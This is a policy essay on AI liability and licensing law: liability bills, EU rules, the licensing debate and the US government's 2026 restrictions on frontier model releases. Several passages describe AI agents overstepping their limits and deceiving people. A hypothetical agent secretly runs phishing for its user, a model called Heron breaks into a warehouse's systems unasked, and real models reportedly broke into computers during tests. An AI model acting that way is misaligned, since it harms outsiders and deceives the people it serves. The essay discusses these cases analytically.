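Weil's second reason is that strict liability rewards care beyond the minimum. Suppose a developer has bought the usual $400 million safeguards, which leave a 0.5% chance of a $50 billion disaster. Monitoring that no other company uses yet would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 0.3%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that can pay in full saves that $100 million in expected damages, so it buys the monitoring. Under a rule that requires only the usual safeguards, it gains nothing by going further. Weil sees a similar weakness in prior approval, because it gives a company little reason to keep improving a model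 once the regulator has approved it.

The third reason, which resembles Trout's argument about insurance, is that liability protects outsiders, who can't pressure a developer by taking their business elsewhere. The patient who died after the attack on the hospitals was one such outsider.

Weil argues that negligence gives developers much weaker reasons for care because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a model at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

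In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard training and testing, but somebody then gets around the safeguards and runs an enormous scam. The developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The tugboat case solves only part of this problem. It lets a court demand a precaution that the industry has neglected, but a developer may have taken every available precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release.

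In a 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed a liability rule close to negligence when it asked California legislators to change a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Developers would be liable after a catastrophe if their safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the harm. Weil objects that the same letter called AI safety a young field whose best practices researchers were still working out. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, following best practice doesn't make it safe, and the responsible choice may be to wait.

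Weil also accepts that liability doesn't reward developers for safety research that mostly benefits their competitors, and that a voter misled by AI-generated propaganda generally has no legal claim. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) adds that liability is a weak tool against governments, which the law often shields from lawsuits and whose officials care more about politics than about damages.

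In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil expects AI harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems. This part of the case for liability is more doubtful. The chatbot lawsuits fit that description, but the break-ins during Anthropic's tests don't, because two of the three organisations affected hadn't noticed them.

### A bill for agents that nobody told to misbehave

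Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, targets harm for which nobody would otherwise be liable. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that even a careful user would not find out. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

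Under SB 358, Weil explains, victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it was.

One proposed rule would make developers liable for harm their model causes only if a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. In effect, the jury would judge the model's behaviour rather than the company's.

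Some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI model knows or intends anything. SB 358 would let a jury infer knowledge or intent from a model's conduct as it would from a person's, unless the developer showed that the inference was wrong.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, for legislators to adopt. The bill would hold a developer strictly liable, as if it were blasting or storing explosives, but only if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. These totals can come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill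 covers general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale.

A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions. This would make a company more cautious about publishing Heron. But copies of the weights would still exist after the strict liability expired. If somebody used them to attack a power grid in the sixth year, the victims would have to prove negligence or a defect.

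The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to shift the costs of a catastrophe to their business customers, and would ban clauses that force victims into private arbitration. If several developers contributed to one model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A companion bill on defective AI products from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

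### One accident under two bills

Suppose a food importer tells Heron to find it cheaper cold storage. Without being asked, Heron breaks into a warehouse company's computers to cancel other customers' bookings and shuts down the freezers in the process, spoiling $30 million worth of food. Larkspur had run every standard test, and the importer had no reason to expect anything like this.

Larkspur would have to pay under SB 358, because a person who broke into the computers and ruined the food would have committed a tort, and the importer is innocent. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply unless a court regarded the spoiled food as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The damage is 3% of that bill's $1 billion threshold, although 34 such accidents in a year would exceed it.

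The results change if the importer had ordered Heron to sabotage the warehouse.

| What happens | Under SB 358 | Under the Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Heron acts unasked and does $30m of damage | Larkspur pays | No claim |
| Heron acts unasked and does $2bn of damage | Larkspur pays | Larkspur pays |
| Importer orders sabotage that does $30m of damage | No claim against Larkspur | No claim |
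| Importer orders sabotage that does $2bn of damage | No claim against Larkspur | Larkspur pays |

Liability under SB 358 depends on whether a human was to blame, while under the institute's bill it depends on how bad the harm was. Neither bill would help the victims much in the third row. The warehouse company could sue the importer, but if the importer had only $5 million, at least $25 million of the loss would stay with the victims unless they could prove that Larkspur was negligent. The hospital attack is similar. SB 358 wouldn't apply because an intruder planned the attack, and since one patient died, the institute's bill would apply only if four days of cancelled operations counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

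A threshold also distorts incentives near it. A safeguard that limited a $1.1 billion accident to $900 million would prevent $200 million of harm but save Larkspur $1.1 billion in strict liability. A safeguard that limited a $900 million accident to $100 million would prevent $800 million of harm but save Larkspur nothing under the bill.

### The proposals in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability law for all AI systems, from chatbots to tools that screen job applicants. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if people misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

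Several details would help the claimants in the earlier examples. The definition of harm includes financial injury, so the hospital group could claim its lost income. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in an AI system, which makes it harder for a developer to deny responsibility for an ability it didn't plan. A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects normally cause. The warehouse company might argue that software wouldn't normally break into a stranger's freezers unless it was defective.

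But the claimant must still prove a defect, and in a claim for careless design that usually means describing a reasonable alternative design. The bill doesn't explain what makes an AI system defective under its strict liability rule, so the courts would have to decide. Until they did, developers wouldn't know whether the rule was much stricter than negligence.

If the developer has no money or is beyond the court's reach, the company using the AI system can be liable in its place. That gives businesses a reason to avoid cheap models from developers nobody can sue. It could also ruin a small firm that bought such a model in good faith. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, but the agent wouldn't have to hold funds to cover a judgment.

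In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That puts the draft closer to SB 358 than to the AI LEAD Act.

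A bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced days earlier would still base liability on fault. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The penalties could be criminal as well as civil, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would also impose a duty of care, but her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. That leaves out bystanders such as the warehouse company, who have the fewest other ways to protect themselves.

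### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress by adopting a law. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so people harmed by older models will have to rely on the 1985 rules.

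The directive addresses the problem of evidence by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

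If Larkspur had released Heron in Europe after the deadline, the patient's family could claim for the death. They would have to show that Heron was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the defect contributed to the death, the intruder's crime wouldn't reduce what Larkspur owed. The hospital group couldn't claim, because the directive only allows claims by individuals and doesn't cover property used solely for business. Developers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although countries may remove that defence in some cases. It could excuse a developer whose model had a truly surprising ability, but Larkspur couldn't rely on it because it had the memo.

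In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of the claims that fall outside these rules by making fault-based lawsuits easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital group would therefore have to prove its case under the law of whichever country it was in. Tran sees both measures as an admission that existing law puts people harmed by AI at a disadvantage in court.

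### Fifty states and their judges

Weil wrote *The case for AI liability* in reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier had supported a ten-year federal ban on many state AI laws, a proposal the Senate later rejected. According to Weil, Frazier fears that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. Frazier also thinks that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply the rules consistently, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while people are still forming their expectations of AI.

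Weil replies with an argument much like Shavell's, that companies should choose the precautions if governments know little about AI. Like Shavell's, this argument supports strict liability better than negligence. Even under strict liability, experts may disagree about whether the model caused the harm.

Weil points out that although state laws differ, the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. Strict liability varies even less, because it contains no list of required precautions that could differ between states. In every state, a developer has the same incentive to make the model safe enough to justify the damages the developer might have to pay.

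How strongly a liability rule influences developers depends on how many states adopt it. Rhode Island has about a third of a percent of the American population. If a $50 billion disaster were spread evenly across the country and each state applied its own law, SB 358 would govern only about $160 million of the harm. Safeguards costing $400 million would then reduce the developer's expected payments under the bill by just $2.4 million. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal rule, and these figures make that case strong.

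### Contracts, innovation and delay

Dean Ball thinks developers and their customers should settle most questions of liability by contract. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that supporters of liability have a point, and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should carry all the risk. But in an exchange with the newsletter's readers, Ball says that judges and juries shouldn't decide such technical matters, and that lawyers would gradually stretch a law about catastrophes until it covered ordinary business.

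A reader replies that the injured person often has no contract with the developer. Somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with a bystander is as much a policy choice as moving it to a careless developer. Only the developer could have spent more on safety. Ball accepts that contracts don't solve catastrophic harm, but suspects that other injuries to complete outsiders will be fairly rare. The two positions are closer than they first look, because Ball is mostly thinking about businesses using AI today. Contracts suit those cases well, though they don't help the warehouse company.

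Ball also cites research that casts doubt on whether lawsuits make companies more careful. This is a fair challenge to Weil, whose argument depends on developers responding to the threat of damages. But much of the research on deterrence concerns doctors and drivers, whose insurers pay most of the claims. A frontier developer with little insurance has more of its own money at stake, but far less experience of being sued.

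Weil responds to the concern that liability would chill innovation by arguing that it discourages a release only when the expected harm starts to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This is true if the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the public, earns its developer $2 billion and has an expected harm of $3 billion. Society would gain $7 billion from the release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Weil expects customers to cover the cost of liability through higher prices. Customers will pay more for a product they value, but not for benefits that go to other people, such as a medical discovery that anyone can use.

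Developers might also move abroad, and Weil concedes that victims could struggle to collect from one with few assets in the United States.

Courts take time to develop even a good liability rule. Judges can rule only on the disputes that reach them, and the Institute for Law & AI warned senators that courts may be slow to respond. Settlements delay the process further by ending cases without rulings that later courts can follow. A statute can state the rule at once, which is a good reason for Congress to act instead of waiting for precedents. Courts would still have to interpret terms like "defective".

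The AI LEAD Act would let people sue as soon as it became law, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This could compensate earlier victims, but it can't change how carefully developers built the models that injured them.

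## Do lawyers and safety researchers really disagree about timing?

Professional training may explain why some people want AI developers to need permission and others want them to face lawsuits. On this account, lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, where judges have built much of the law case by case, trust courts to deal with harm after it happens. Safety researchers, who study how AI models could fail or escape control, want somebody to stop a dangerous model before its release. Both professions have habits that point this way, but many people who have written about AI don't follow them.

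### Why a lawyer might prefer courts

A common-law judge decides one dispute at a time, on facts that both sides have argued over, and later judges extend or narrow the ruling. US federal courts refuse to answer hypothetical questions. A lawyer trained this way may see a rule written before anyone has been hurt as guesswork. Early legal writing on AI also started from existing law. Kaminski, a law professor, recalls in *The Developing Law of AI* that it mostly dealt with what happens when a machine replaces a person, such as what becomes of tort liability when a car has no human driver. She also warns that risk regulation "comes with baggage".

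Common law normally puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrain somebody else. Approval regulation reverses it.

English lawyers have long distrusted official permission. Until 1695, English printers needed a licence for most books. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone defined freedom of the press as the absence of such restraints on publication, but accepted that the law could punish a harmful book afterwards. A. V. Dicey's influential 1885 textbook treated wide official discretion as a threat to the rule of law. American courts inherited this suspicion of prior restraint, meaning bans imposed before publication, and it could limit what a licence for AI models may forbid.

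Many lawyers also value redress for its own sake. Suppose one rule allows ten accidents and compensates every victim, while another allows eight and compensates nobody. Someone who only counts accidents will choose the second rule, but someone who thinks wrongdoers owe something to the people they injure may choose the first. Lawyers disagree about this. Posner, a judge, valued lawsuits mainly because they deter carelessness.

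### Why a safety researcher might prefer approval

Safety researchers spend much of their time on extreme outcomes, which some of them think are not so rare. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to estimate the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues also describe it as a summary of beliefs, not a calibrated forecast. Still, anyone who believes something like it has little reason to wait for case law, because few cases can be resolved in five years. Megan Garcia's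 suit against Character Technologies, for example, lasted about 15 months and ended without a ruling on causation.

Safety engineering also discourages waiting for harm to reveal faults. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about once in a billion flight hours. They do most of this work through analysis and tests before the aircraft carries passengers. Crash investigations have taught designers a great deal, but engineers would not propose relying on crashes as the main way to find weak parts. Computer security specialists similarly look for vulnerabilities in software before intruders find them.

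Many safety researchers also judge a rule by the harm it prevents, so paying victims afterwards counts for less. This way of thinking isn't foreign to the common law. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, gave it a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

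B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a precaution would remove a 5% chance of a $500 billion disaster, the formula requires it at any cost below $25 billion. A safety researcher could do the same calculation, but the court does it after the accident, when it is too late to protect the victims.

A proposal can call for control before release without calling for a strict licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies begin by sharing the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies would then take over more of the testing, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a release. If the tests didn't show that a model was safe enough, regulators could ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

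### Lawyers who want prior approval

One of the best-known proposals for approving algorithms before sale came from a lawyer. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) argued that criminal law and tort would be inadequate for the problems that complex algorithms raise, and that a federal agency like the FDA should approve certain classes of algorithm before anyone could sell or distribute them. Such an agency could provide federal uniformity, expert judgement and review before a product reaches the market, all of which courts do badly. Fifty state court systems can't easily produce uniform rules, and a judge who hears a contract dispute one week and an AI case the next may lack the expertise.

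In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale go further and would make high-risk AI unlawful until its provider showed that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. They expect that lawsuits will take years and often won't set a useful precedent before major damage occurs. They think that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed ex post".

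Malgieri and Pasquale's most original argument is that withdrawing a product can harm people who have come to depend on it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but report that many users were emotionally distressed when the services disappeared. By then, either blocking the services or leaving them available could harm people, a dilemma that a decision before launch would have avoided.

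To keep the work manageable, Malgieri and Pasquale suggest applying their proposal first to the largest companies, and give the example of AI systems that affect more than a million people. A new product could reach that many people before its developer had to prove anything, which would lose part of the advantage of regulating before harm occurs.

Some lawyers who want licensing worry mostly about discrimination, manipulation and invasions of privacy rather than catastrophe. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also considers much more than catastrophes. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell a drug without evidence will pay for the research. Lawsuits are less likely to get a company to run an expensive study.

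Other legal writers have worked on making pre-release approval possible. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) starts from the view that restricting dangerous releases is in the public interest, then examines which rules American courts would uphold. Gregory Smith, who co-wrote the RAND primer on tort law, has also written in support of licensing, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. They also cite Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability and insurance can do much for AI safety and would rather require more transparency.

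### Safety campaigners and technologists who break the pattern

The Future of Life Institute is about as committed to preventing AI catastrophes as any organisation, yet it wrote the model bill on strict liability. It supports prior control as well as liability. In September 2026 it signed a letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 18 other groups. The signatories asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also asked Congress to let states add their own rules, but did not ask for a licence for each model. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen also signed, so safety specialists are not the only ones making these demands.

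The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also wanted both kinds of control. In 2024 they and their co-authors asked governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable AI models, and to hold developers legally accountable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

Kapoor and Narayanan, also computer scientists, oppose licensing. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier shares Tutt's doubts about judges' expertise but concludes that states should hold back.

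| Author | Training or role | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Law | Approval before sale for some algorithms | Tort and criminal law can't cope with complex algorithms |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Law | Licences for high-risk AI | Money can't make up for some wrongs |
| Weil | Law | Strict liability | It works even if people disagree about the risk |
| Frazier | Law | Against a patchwork of state liability rules | States and judges lack expertise |
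| Bengio and Hinton | Computer science | Licences for the most capable models, plus liability | The risks may be extreme |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Computer science | Against licensing | It is hard to enforce and favours large companies |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety campaigning | Strict liability for catastrophes, plus compulsory evaluation | Developers should answer for the damage |

These examples show that professional training doesn't determine a person's position, but they can't establish how common each position is, because people who publish on AI policy are unusual in either profession.

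The two professions have also worked together. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco and agreed on shared propositions and a research agenda, according to Lawfare. The meeting was at the Center for AI Safety, so the lawyers who came probably took the risks more seriously than most lawyers do.

### What surveys have asked

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 92 specialists invited, 51 replied, about half of them from those companies. Among those who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, and 98% wanted outside audits.

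This is weak evidence of support for licensing. The survey asked what companies should do, so an opponent of government approval could agree with nearly all of it. Support was lower when a statement involved government. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment scored 1.9, but notifying a government body before deployment scored 0.9. Company staff rated notification 0.5 and academics rated it 1.5, though with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues compared respondents by employer and gender, not by discipline, so a lawyer at an AI company counted as company staff.

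A poll by Generation Lab (2023) addressed the choice between licensing and liability more directly. Generation Lab asked 213 computer science professors at leading American universities how to regulate AI, and the options included "liability frameworks". No more than 16% chose any one option. They agreed more about who should be in charge. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reports that 37% of the same professors chose a federal agency, 16% chose Congress and 3% chose the private sector. Those who want an agency may want it to issue licences, or only to collect incident reports. The poll didn't include anyone outside computer science.

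In Europe, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 policymakers, researchers and other specialists in two rounds in 2024. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. That answer is consistent with both licensing and liability. Some respondents suggested high standards like the FDA's, and some still saw a law like the AI Liability Directive as an important addition. In the first round, 48% thought severe restrictions on larger and more capable models were desirable, and 24% thought them undesirable. Ojanen and colleagues grouped academics in law, ethics and AI governance together, and the panel is too small to reveal much about any of them.

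*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martinez and Winter, 2022) describes the largest survey of legal academics, with more than 500 respondents at universities around the English-speaking world. About three quarters agreed that law can feasibly and predictably influence the world at least 100 years from now, and answers were similar for risks from AI specifically. Respondents also thought that the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as it does now. This counts against the idea that lawyers ignore remote dangers. But it is easy to favour protecting future generations in the abstract, and the survey didn't ask whether regulators should approve dangerous products before release or courts should deal with them afterwards.

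None of these surveys compares lawyers with AI researchers on the choice between licensing and liability, so they do not show whether the two professions disagree on average.

### How courts and agencies act before harm

Even a lawyer who trusts courts doesn't have to wait for an injury, because a court can order someone not to cause a threatened harm. English lawyers call this a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction, though the claimant has to show more than fear. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper maker who needed clean river water asked an English court to stop a chemical company from heaping waste on the bank upstream. The judge refused because the danger wasn't imminent and the company might find a way to keep the waste out of the river. The paper maker could return to court if that changed.

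Claimants sometimes win. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine near the village of Wilsonville, after experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. The owner had to dig up and remove the waste, even though the state's environmental agency had given the site a permit. In this case the court was more cautious than the licensing authority. But the trial took 104 days, and AI developers now sometimes finish a new model in less time.

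A preliminary injunction is faster, because it holds things in place until the trial. The US Supreme Court tightened the requirements in a 2008 case about the Navy's use of sonar. The claimant must show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Legal and engineering habits really do conflict here. A $500 billion disaster with a 5% chance of happening is still unlikely, so a judge who applied the test literally would refuse the order. The hospital group would have a further problem with Heron, because even if an attack on some hospital was likely, an attack on this particular group might not be.

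Legislators can lower the proof of harm that a court needs before it acts. In 1975 a federal appeals court told a mining company to stop dumping waste rock into Lake Superior within a reasonable time. Nobody could prove that fibres from the rock were harming the people who drank the water, but the federal pollution law allowed the court to act on a danger to health. A law on frontier AI could similarly let a judge consider both the probability and the size of a possible disaster.

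Legislators chose licences for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and lawyers in those fields spend much of their time on permits, hearings and appeals. An administrative lawyer in Washington may therefore find prior approval more natural than a trial lawyer does. German administrative law has a standard term for prior approval, roughly "prohibition subject to permission", and EU chemicals law has followed the rule "no data, no market" since 2007. Malgieri and Pasquale, who write mainly about EU law, could build on the proposed AI Act, which already required checks before some products went on sale.

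Legal tradition is still a poor guide to what a country will do. West Germany, where thalidomide first went on sale, didn't pass a law requiring approval of new drugs until 1976. The United States, a common-law country, had begun to require evidence of safety decades earlier.

### What explains the disagreement better

Technical researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often. Saeri and colleagues' panel seems far more alarmed, but the two results conflict less than they appear to, because somebody can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The 2024 survey also took place two years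 before AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

The test-or-release example shows how much these beliefs matter. If a dangerous model would do $500 billion of damage, a $2 billion test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. Two people who put that chance at 0.2% and 5% will disagree about compulsory testing even if they have the same legal training.

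Trust in government can divide people who agree about the risk. Suppose two people both put the chance of disaster at 1%. The test then prevents $4 billion of expected loss at a cost of $2 billion. But if the regulator wrongly refused more than about a fifth of safe models, the lost benefits would cancel the gain. Someone who expects that many wrong refusals, or expects officials to favour established companies, will oppose approval without being any less worried about AI. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* describes an "onslaught" of AI regulation, and its list of proposals includes expanded liability as well as licensing. Critics like these care more about how much the law should interfere at all than about when it does.

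The right time to intervene also depends on the kind of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an attack on critical infrastructure may leave no time for a response, while biased lending causes damage slowly. They expect a good system to need both rules beforehand and remedies afterward. A lawyer who usually handles discrimination cases and a researcher who studies cyberattacks may reach different but sensible views on timing because they are considering different harms.

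Commercial interests may also influence views on timing. Microsoft endorsed licensing in May 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing*. OpenAI endorsed it the same month but had dropped the idea by June 2026. Professional training can't easily explain that change. OpenAI may have learned something about how well regulators work, but by then it also had far more revenue to lose if licensing delayed a release.

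Professional training probably has some influence on people's views, most of all on who should have to prove what and how likely a disaster must be before anyone can stop a release. A survey could measure that influence by giving lawyers and AI researchers the same description of a model, the chance that it causes a disaster, and the regulator's error rate, then asking who should decide on its release. If the two groups still disagreed, it would be much less likely that they did so because they held different beliefs about the risk or the regulator's competence.

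## What happened when the US government controlled model releases in 2026?

In June 2026, US officials restricted access to three frontier models, although Congress had not passed any law on who should decide about access or what a developer must prove. This is the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier AI, though the government denies that it was licensing.

### From voluntary review to a withdrawn model

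In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, like the imaginary Heron. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review, in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

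A voluntary review misses any model whose developer declines to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users'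 nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which made Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests.

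OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which took place the next day.

### The framework and the accord

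A White House official said the review framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The administration shared the details only with participating companies. On 4 August, it went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

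By September the public also knew that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. They promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

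Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open turning the steps into law "over time".

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

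The review framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The White House does not appear to have published it since. As of early December, Congress had not passed a law on model releases, and the Commerce Department still had whatever power it used in June.

### How a letter took a model offline

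The government has not published the June letter or named its legal basis. Lawyers think it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Under this law, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular activity.

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they impose a new requirement. An "is informed" letter avoids this step because existing regulations let the department require a licence by notifying a company directly. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. Speed and secrecy make sense if a shipment is about to leave for a foreign weapons programme. The department has used these letters fairly regularly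 to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that it covers ordinary use of a model. Export controls fit a model's weights best, because the weights are technology that can be sent abroad. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers who could have fixed the problem.

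The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the answers.

The broadest theory is that any remote use of a model by a foreigner is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, so no court ruled on any of these theories.

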